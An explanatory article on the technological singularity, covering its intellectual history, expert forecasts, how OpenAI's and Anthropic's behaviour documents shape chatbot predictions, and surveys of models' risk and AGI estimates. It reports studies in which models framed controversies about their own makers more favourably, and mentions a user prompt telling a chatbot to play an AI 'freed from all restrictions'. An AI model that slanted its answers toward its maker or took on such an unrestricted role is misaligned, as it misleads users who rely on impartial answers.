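# How language models answer questions about the technological singularity, and whether they should forecast it

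## The singularity, and what people ask language models about it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence improves so fast that human affairs change beyond ordinary prediction. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and for a long time few people outside computing took much interest. People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude when machines will overtake humans, whether a singularity is coming and how likely it is to end badly.

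A typical question is "Will there be a technological singularity by 2035?" The companies that build chatbots can influence the answer, so they have to decide whether the chatbot should give its own forecast or only report what people think. The decision is difficult, partly because people mean quite different things by "singularity".

### Where the idea comes from

Versions of the idea predate the computer. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction. He eventually expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

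Most later writers repeat an argument made by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. In 1965 he restated the idea as a short deduction, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century.

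Good's deduction shows that a better designer could build a better designer, but not how much better. If each generation of machines added only nine tenths as much improvement as the one before, the total improvement would never exceed ten times the first step, and progress would level off instead of exploding as Good expected.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied the word "singularity" to Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, interfaces that join people closely to machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Because the first three depended largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that nobody could stop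 it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that outlawed the research would hand the lead to someone else. But he acknowledged that the singularity might never happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, because hardware progress might then level off before any machine could wake up.

Vinge also describes the singularity as a limit on foresight, a point past which "our models must be discarded". By that definition, people can try to forecast when it will arrive, but they can hardly forecast what comes after.

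The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known date. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a period in which technological change becomes so fast and so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, as people merge with their machines. Kurzweil relies on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress is exponential because each technology helps people build the next. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

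The year 2045 comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That would pay for a billion $1,000 machines, so one year's new machines would match the computing capacity of all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and a year's production would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

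AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, asks why Kurzweil dates the singularity to a billionfold excess rather than to parity, which would come more than a decade earlier and already be disruptive. His calculation doesn't justify that choice. It is also weak on software. Kurzweil accepts that hardware alone is not enough and argues that brain science is also advancing exponentially, but he does not convert that progress into years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

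### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks a chatbot about the singularity may want to know about a related concept. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Both terms describe a machine, whereas the singularity is a period of history. A person can expect AGI without a singularity, for instance because they think laboratories, factories and regulators would keep working at their old speed. Existential risk from AI, informally "p(doom)", is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Vinge and Kurzweil both expected a singularity but differed on how it might turn out. Vinge thought the world after it could be "pretty bad", with extinction among the possibilities,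 while Kurzweil looked forward to living as long as he wanted.

Surveys that ask separately about human-level AI and an intelligence explosion get different answers to the two questions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled 170 people in and around AI research in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the words "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which they feared would associate the questionnaire with particular groups, and asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040. Asked to suppose that it existed, respondents gave a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and 75% within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected human-level machines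 but thought Good's intelligence explosion unlikely, at least in its sudden form. The survey asked about the outcome for humanity separately.

Kurzweil's own timetable shows how much this matters for the 2035 question. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 sequel, AI will pass human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, superintelligence will arrive during the 2030s, and the Singularity will come by 2045. On that timetable, the answer for 2035 could well be "no" even though machines would already surpass people by almost every measure.

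### When forecasters expect it

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a large survey of expert opinion, with answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy on shorter-range questions in forecasting tournaments. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

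The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though this is only an approximation because the two medians may come from different people.

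The panel's closest equivalent to a singularity forecast used a scale on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, and level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans, the same comparison Vinge chose. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of being at level 10 in 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. An answer about 2035 based on this panel would presumably start somewhat below these figures.

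There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Some of the panel's nearer-term forecasts were becoming outdated before the survey closed. Panelists predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Other groups expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its 2025 survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

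Wording moves the dates as much as the choice of respondents does. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a much-quoted median of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 median, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. That figure is for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked the same about every *occupation*, the median was 2116. AI Impacts gives both definitions, and it is hard to see how the medians could be 69 years apart, given that occupations consist of tasks. Superforecasters' answers also vary with the wording. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a follow-up survey, which defined AGI as cheap AI that fully replaces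 human labour or transforms the economy just as profoundly, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

### Whether it has already begun

In 2026 leaders of two large AI companies said that the singularity had arrived or was near. On 25 July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *Relentless* podcast: "We are now, like, in the singularity". Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined the singularity for ABC News readers as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. By 6 December Altman had moved it to the near future, saying on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, defined it differently for Newsweek readers, as a turning point at which AI outruns human control and comprehension. In the same interview Altman described full recursive self-improvement,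 in which AI raises its own intelligence without human help, as a button that nobody has yet pushed, and he called for limits on it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more careful case to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as AI drastically speeding up overall scientific and technical progress, until humans struggle to keep up. Clark thinks the singularity is in its early stages. He points to viruses that researchers have designed with AI, AI systems that operate laboratory equipment, and AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. He also says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

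These examples are good evidence that AI has begun to do frontier science, but weaker evidence for the singularity as Clark defines it, because he tells his audience to *expect* science as a whole to accelerate in the coming years. Volume of code is also a poor measure of discovery. Clark acknowledges that he is both a narrator of events in AI and an agent behind them.

Within days of Altman's July remark, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected the claim outright in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). The university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives their reason, which is that AI so far cannot learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. This conflicts with Clark less than it seems to. A model in use generally keeps the settings it got from training, and people still organise the training of its successor. AI can do a growing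 share of that work, as Clark reports, without any single system rewriting itself. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on how much human involvement the definition allows.

The political scientists Fisher and Severini divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They think much of the disagreement comes from three questions that expertise in AI does not settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead to predict, and what shape technological progress takes in the long run.

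The question of shape is easy to illustrate. By Fisher and Severini's account, Kurzweil accepts that any one technology follows an S-curve, rising fast and then flattening, but holds that a steeper curve always succeeds it. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, also model AI as a sum of S-curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is the starting level, and each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ at which growth is fastest, and a width wᵢ that sets its pace. Jin and colleagues fitted the curve to yearly counts of notable AI systems up to 2023, found that growth in the present wave peaks around 2024, and concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Counts of systems measure activity more than ability, and the data stop before most of what Clark describes. A more serious problem is that the forecast holds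 only "if no fundamental technological innovation emerges". Fitting past data can't show whether Kurzweil is right to assume that another wave will come or Jin and colleagues are right to assume that it won't, because a wave that hasn't started has produced no data.

Some of the dispute has become more factual since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025. Researchers can measure how much of their own work AI does, but they still have to choose what they would need to measure before calling the result a singularity.

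### How a chatbot comes to answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. To produce a reply, the computer picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats.

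At this stage, a model given the 2035 question might continue with more exam questions or a quarrel from an internet forum, because its training text contains such continuations. To turn it into an assistant, developers add post-training, in which they train the model further on example replies and on ratings of its own replies, so that the favoured kinds of reply become more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from post-training, including its readiness to offer an opinion. The company running the chatbot can also place a system prompt, a set of written instructions, ahead of the user's message. In some products the model can call up a web search, and the software then adds the results to the text the model continues from. Without a search, a model whose training text ends in the summer of 2026 has no information about Clark's lecture.

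A model may reply by reporting other people's views, such as "In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance this century." A reader can check that against the survey. The model may instead give a first-person forecast, a probability or date that it states as its own estimate, such as "I would put it at about 10%." Readers can't check that figure against a document, but later events might show whether it was right, provided someone defined beforehand what would count as a singularity. Users also ask for fiction and advocacy, such as a story set in 2036 or the most persuasive case that the singularity will arrive by 2030. The reply may then be a page of confident dates, even though the user didn't ask for an estimate.

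In practice these categories overlap. "Most experts doubt it" is phrased as a report, but it depends on which experts are counted, and the medians of the two surveys above, from 2025 and 2026, are about twenty years apart. A user can also tell a chatbot to play an AI freed from all restrictions and give a date for the singularity. The answer is fiction phrased as a forecast, and people who see a screenshot of it without the request may well take it for the chatbot's prediction.

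## What developers instruct their models to say about the future

The companies that build chatbots try to decide in advance which of these replies a user gets. They write a document describing how a model should behave, then use it to train the model and judge its output. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its model, Claude, a constitution. Constantin notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

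OpenAI changes its Model Spec often. *Introducing the Model Spec* announced the first version in May 2024, with defaults such as "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The version of 27 October 2025 set out detailed rules that bear on predictions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI added principles for teenage users that December, in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). In August 2026, it clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A user who asks what to study "given that the singularity arrives in 2030" is relying on such a premise.

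On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and dropped most of its style rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, compared the old and new texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The 2025 clauses are therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to the spec's exact current wording.

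### Hedging without percentages

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor developers (here, the companies that build products on OpenAI's models) can override the highest-level rules. Both can override defaults such as honesty and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't want a model's factual stance to drift quietly during a conversation. The weakest rules, which OpenAI calls guidelines, include those on expressing uncertainty, and context alone can override them.

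The 2025 text lists "predictions of future states" among five causes of uncertainty. At least two of the others also apply to the 2035 question, because the model's information may be out of date and the user may mean any of several things by "singularity". OpenAI tells the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake would harm the user more. Under this guidance, someone considering cashing in a pension because of the singularity should get a plainer warning than someone settling a bet.

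By default, the model should express uncertainty in ordinary words, such as "I think" or "It might be", and give percentages or confidence intervals only if the user or developer explicitly requests them. It can answer the 2035 question with "I think it's unlikely", but should say "I'd put it at about 10%" only if asked for a number. It is unclear whether "How likely is it?" counts as an explicit request for one.

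The rule concerns the model's own uncertainty, so the model can presumably still quote percentages from expert surveys. The user then gets exact figures for the experts' forecasts but a verbal estimate for the model's, which one reader may take to mean 5% and another 30%. OpenAI has since cut back similar style guidance, so the rule may no longer apply.

OpenAI also tells its models how to handle ambiguous questions. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York, state that assumption, answer, and offer to cover any other Rochester. Asking which one they mean before giving any answer counts as a violation. A model that applied this to the 2035 question would pick a meaning of "singularity", perhaps the point at which AI research runs without people, answer for that meaning, and mention that other meanings would change the answer.

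One of OpenAI's worked examples comes close to forecasting. A user asks why the fictional Acme Company wants to buy another firm, and Acme has never given its reasons. OpenAI marks two replies as violations, one that states the motive as fact and one that says "it's all just speculation at this point". The approved reply describes what reports have suggested, adds other possible motives and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. The same lesson applies to the singularity, even though Acme's managers know their motive and nobody knows whether there will be a singularity by 2035. A model that has survey results and arguments available should not answer only that nobody knows.

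### Ranking answers that nobody can mark yet

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of an uncertain question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works well for a question about the capital of Australia, because a grader can look up the answer and see which outcome the model produced, but it gives much less guidance for the 2035 question.

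The first difficulty is that OpenAI's ranking puts the five outcomes in order but doesn't show how much better each is than the next. Whether the model should answer confidently, hedge or stay silent depends on those gaps. Suppose the model's best answer is "no", with a probability p of being right. If the outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, a confident answer earns 4p − 2 on average, a hedged one earns 2p − 1 and silence earns 0. The model should then be confident when p is above one half and silent when it is below, and hedging is never the best choice. If the outcomes are worth 3, 2, 0, −1 and −6 points, hedging is best when p is between one third and five sixths. Both scales fit the ranking, but a model with p at 70% should be confident on the first and hedge on the second.

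The ranking also doesn't account for probabilities. If a model gives the singularity a 10% chance, the outcome alone won't show whether the forecast was right. Only many such forecasts would show whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

No one can check a model's answer about whether the singularity will happen by 2035 until the end of that year, and perhaps not even then. Sam Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity was already under way, so by the standard he used that month, a hedged "no" was already wrong. People who train a model this year can reward it for quoting a survey correctly or sounding suitably unsure, but not for being right about 2035, so training on such questions presumably strengthens those two habits.

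### Objectivity, opinions and agendas

The 2025 text tells the model to take an objective point of view by default. On factual questions the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and on moral questions it should generally describe the considerations without taking a stance. A forecast fits neither case well, because it is a factual matter but the fact that would settle it doesn't exist yet.

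When there are several perspectives, OpenAI asks the model to give each one space in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. Those two measures can differ, and a model that uses surveys to measure acceptance still has to choose which survey to present first.

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, thinks objectivity is too incoherent to serve as a standard. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), he points out that a speaker can deceive people using only true facts. Training a model to leave people's beliefs unchanged wouldn't help either, because the model would lie to stop them changing their minds. He proposes "maximum equal approval" instead. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective,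 and the same percentage of each side should approve.

Researchers could run this test on answers about the singularity by showing an answer to people who expect AI to remake society and to people who doubt it, then comparing the approval rates. But approval measures fairness, and a forecast also has to be accurate. Both camps might approve an answer that gave each half the space and left the reader thinking the chances were even, although almost none of the forecasters surveyed would put the chance by 2035 that high. Stray designed his test for political disputes, where often no later event shows that one side was right.

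The 2025 text is less clear on whether the model may offer its own view. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI accepts the reply that it has no opinions but can present various perspectives. When a user insists that it pick a side in an unnamed debate, the model flips an imaginary coin in the approved reply. When a user asks for a "take", the model should present its answer as inherently subjective instead of expressing uncertainty. That last instruction suits a question about films but is poorly suited to a forecast, because later events can count against a claim like "probably not by 2035", and calling the claim subjective hides this.

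OpenAI also forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints as steering. It also counts refusing to engage with controversial topics, which it regards as implicitly endorsing the status quo. A chatbot that declined to discuss the singularity would therefore break the rule, but one that described other people's forecasts and withheld its own probably would not, because it would have engaged with the topic and hidden no evidence.

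Outside OpenAI's own products, a developer can change much of this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies, although the user may not know about the instruction. An investment app could presumably tell the model to argue that superintelligence is close. For ChatGPT, OpenAI commits to never intentionally compromising objectivity through system messages.

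The October 2026 rewrite of OpenAI's Model Spec makes it easier to defend a model that gives its own forecast. According to Constantin, the model can now take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty, one of the five values, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Human agency, another of the five, means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A forecast given with its reasons might do much more for that ability than a bare number, which does little.

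OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it rewrote the spec because models need good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The 2035 question is difficult because a user who asks it has asked for an answer but hasn't clearly asked for the model's own, so "when asked" can be read either way.

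### Calibration and reticence in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains why at length. Mowshowitz's earlier *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* described OpenAI's approach as a chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. He thinks the October 2026 rewrite of the Model Spec has, if anything, widened the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on virtue.

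The constitution asks Claude to be calibrated, with confidence that matches the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. No such body has an official date for the singularity, and the nearest equivalent is the median of an expert survey. The clause implies that Claude need not repeat that median if the evidence supports a different date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated AI's software skills for 2026, but one short-range miss is a weak reason for a model to overrule the panel's AGI date, which is decades away.

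Askell and colleagues also condemn "epistemic cowardice", which is giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people. "Opinions differ, and the future is hard to predict" could be an example, or it could be an honest report of very wide uncertainty. A reader who sees only that reply can't tell which. Asking for a number helps somewhat. If the chatbot readily answers "under 5%", its first reply left out something the user would have wanted to know.

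At the same time, under the constitution, Claude should be wary of actively promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people. A chatbot that tells millions of people AGI will come in 2040 could make a whole society's opinions more alike, and spread the same error widely if the forecast is wrong. On contested questions, Claude may decline to share its view as long as it acknowledges having one.

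Claude can often meet both demands, because calibration concerns how confident an answer should be and the warning about scale concerns how hard Claude should push it. Claude could describe the main forecasts and the reasons for them, then give its own estimate if the user wants it, without arguing for it. The question "Will there be a technological singularity by 2035?" is harder. A well-informed friend would take it as a request for their opinion, while someone worried about a chatbot's influence on millions of people would take it as a request for information. The constitution leaves the choice to Claude's judgment, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the same reply complies.

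Claude's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both sides understand are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Claude can therefore write the fiction and advocacy that users ask for without lying, however improbable the dates given for the singularity. OpenAI similarly doesn't count a satirical article with invented government statistics as lying, because the user can't reasonably expect it to be true.

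The distinction between performative and sincere assertions is less clear when people use role-play to get a better forecast. A user might write, "You are a superforecaster. What is the probability of a singularity by 2035?" The role is pretence, but the user wants a real estimate and will probably read the answer as one. An assertion is performative only if both sides understand it that way, so Claude should treat this answer as sincere and hold it to the ordinary standard of honesty.

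### The developer's own stake

A company that sells AI has an interest in what its chatbot says about AI's future, because predictions of rapid progress may attract investors and predictions of catastrophe may attract regulators. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. When a user asks whether the singularity has begun, Claude should therefore treat Jack Clark's lecture as it would one by an executive of any other AI company.

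As an exception to this rule, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's own conduct could cause the company. A news story headlined "Claude gives humanity a 20% chance of extinction" might well count as reputational harm, so the exception could push Claude towards the bland answers that Anthropic condemns elsewhere in the constitution. OpenAI has the same problem in a milder form. In its introduction to the 2025 text, it lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals. OpenAI says that this introduction is not a direct instruction to the model but should help to resolve ambiguity, and a question about the singularity involves plenty of ambiguity.

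There is some evidence that models favour their makers. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?*, an evidence review written by ChatGPT-6.2 and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), describes a preregistered audit in which models from four of seven providers framed controversies about their own makers more favourably than comparable controversies about other companies. In a separate study, models recommended AI in career, education and investment advice even when the user had not mentioned it. A chatbot's summary of research is weak evidence, and neither study tested forecasts. Still, the second finding is more worrying for the 2035 question, because a general bias in favour of AI could raise a forecast even when the model's maker is not mentioned.

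### Whether models follow the rules

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as their documents describe. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to its ideals. OpenAI gives reasons for this in its account of the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text, since OpenAI usually describes how it expects its models to behave up to three months later. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right replies in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere.

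OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) picked out 225 clauses and, with help from AI models, wrote 596 short test conversations, each with a note on what would count as compliance. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation. The tested model then replied, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking read the Model Spec, the conversation and the note and scored the reply from 1 to 7. It scored each reply five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, in 84% and 87%.

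Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that part of the rise happened because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote some of the rules. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in real use. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, so the overall scores are very weak evidence about any one rule, such as the one on predictions. For questions like the 2035 one, the grader can check that a reply hedges, but not whether it hedges by the right amount.

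*SpecEval* (2025), a study from outside OpenAI, tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from published specifications. It automatically generated questions aimed at each statement, adapted them to the model under test and had a language model judge the replies. It checked whether each developer's specification, its model's replies and its own models' judgments were consistent, and found gaps of up to 20%. In one example about the future, GPT-4.1 gave a user unrealistic guarantees, although OpenAI wanted its models to be "rationally optimistic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged by the same statement, offered more balanced encouragement. These models are now old, and one example can't show how often such failures happen. It does show that a model can break a rule about the future by sounding too sure of a good outcome, which a test for refusals would miss.

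Outsiders can only notice such failures if they can read the rules. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic writes mainly for Claude. The current web version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* acknowledges that it favours precision over accessibility and covers topics that may interest human readers less. The legal scholar Yuval Shany disagrees, arguing in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that people may well want the details of a document that affects them so directly, and that Anthropic should have written a version for them. His point applies to anyone who gets an evasive answer about the singularity and wants to know whether Anthropic intended it. That reader may still be looking at the wrong document, because Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and has some specialised models that don't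 fully fit it.

OpenAI's current text differs from the 2025 version in at least one way, because it lets the model take a side when asked. The two documents allow some of the following replies to the 2035 question and exclude others.

| Reply | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to discuss the singularity | No | No, if the purpose is to avoid controversy |
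| "It's all speculation", with nothing further | No | No, if the vagueness is deliberate |
| Reporting other people's forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting forecasts and openly withholding its own | Probably | Yes |
| Its own estimate in words | Yes, with suitable hedging | Yes, if it doesn't press the view on the user |
| Its own estimate as a percentage | Only on explicit request | Yes, on the same condition |
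| A story or one-sided case | Yes, on request | Yes, as a performative assertion |

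## The numbers models give, and where they come from

Developers' rules cover when a model may give a percentage, but not what the percentage should be. The best evidence on the percentages comes from Kauk's (2026) survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The typical model answered 10%. AI researchers disagree widely on the same question, so the agreement among models needs an explanation.

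### A survey of 241 models

Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and it sets no time limit. Each model also had to give a 90% confidence range for the probability, pick the most likely cause from a list of four, and briefly explain its answer.

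Kauk sent the requests through OpenRouter, a platform that offers access to many companies' models. The models had no system prompt or web access, so they answered from their training alone. Many models have a setting for how much reasoning text they produce before they answer, and Kauk tried every available setting five times on 6 November 2026. The 3,330 requests cost about $35 in total, and 97% produced a usable answer.

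| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority of them gave very high probabilities, up to 100%. Hardly any models did.

Part of the difference in spread arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which cancels out some chance variation, whereas each researcher answered once. The reliability of a single answer was 0.54, which means that about half of the variation between single answers came from lasting differences between models or settings and the rest from chance. For the average of five answers, reliability was 0.85. Based on these figures, single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 5.8 points instead of 4.6, still only a quarter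 of the researchers' 23. So the models do agree with each other more than the researchers do. But a user who asks two chatbots once each and gets 8% and 12% has learned very little about how the chatbots differ.

The researchers' disagreement is unsurprising, because there is no standard method for calculating this risk, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and people mean different things by "doom". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes earlier work that found two camps among experts. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones.

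Prominent people's figures are mostly closer together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within the next decade alone at over 10%. One exception is the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at about 99%.

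Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. By Kauk's calculation, a typical model would give 7.0% if it cost $0.03 per million word fragments of input and 13.2% if it cost $16. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher estimates than those from American developers, equivalent to about 12% instead of 10%, but the evidence for a regional difference is weak. Release date made no clear difference to the estimates, but newer models agreed more closely with one another. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones.

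Longer reasoning hardly changed the risk estimates but widened the ranges around them. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper limit was 1.5 points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting.

Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of answers, competition between companies or countries in 10%, accidents inside organisations in 1%, and deliberate misuse in almost none. Kauk shuffled the order of the four causes for every request, so their position in the list can't explain this. But the question's wording may have favoured loss of control, because permanent disempowerment of humanity is already close to a description of it. A question about an AI-related disaster that kills a million people might get many more answers about misuse.

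### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Kauk asked about risk. The main study that asked about dates is much older. *AI Predicts AGI* (Davide, Torre and colleagues, 2024) asked 16 leading models of mid-2024 for the probability of AGI by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of about 12%. The abstract attributes the highest figure to GPT-4o, but the results table attributes it to Perplexity's pplx-70b-online and lists GPT-4o at 45%.

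The prompt set a demanding test for AGI, which would count as achieved if an AI won a journalism prize under a human pen name, discovered an unexpected cancer treatment with colleagues who didn't know it was an AI, and ran a multinational company for a year with record profits. The prompt also gave a starting probability of 1% and asked for a mathematical or statistical model.

Most of the 16 models responded with a Bayesian calculation, which multiplies the starting odds of an event by a factor that reflects how strongly the evidence favours it. The prompt gave no guidance on this factor, so the models had to invent it. The lowest forecast, 3%, and the highest, 47.6%, both used this method and started from a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Reaching 3% takes a factor of about 3, and reaching 47.6% takes a factor of about 90. The whole gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from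 the invented factors.

Davide and colleagues found that the models' median estimate was close to the 10% chance of human-level AI by 2027 reported in a survey of researchers. This similarity means little, because the two figures are for different years and different definitions of AGI. Davide and colleagues also say that the models and the researchers got different instructions.

Nobody could check a forecast for 2030 in 2024, so Davide and colleagues had the models mark one another's work. Each model scored all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as a clear rationale, comparisons with earlier technologies and a sufficiently complex statistical model. The marking was fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.79. This shows that the models share a standard, but not that forecasts which meet it are accurate. None of the nine criteria depends on whether AGI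 arrives, so a well-argued 3% and a well-argued 47.6% could both get full marks. The model that gave the highest probability also got the best marks. Davide and colleagues then adjusted the weight of each marker to bring the combined forecast closer to that of human experts, which also measures agreement rather than accuracy.

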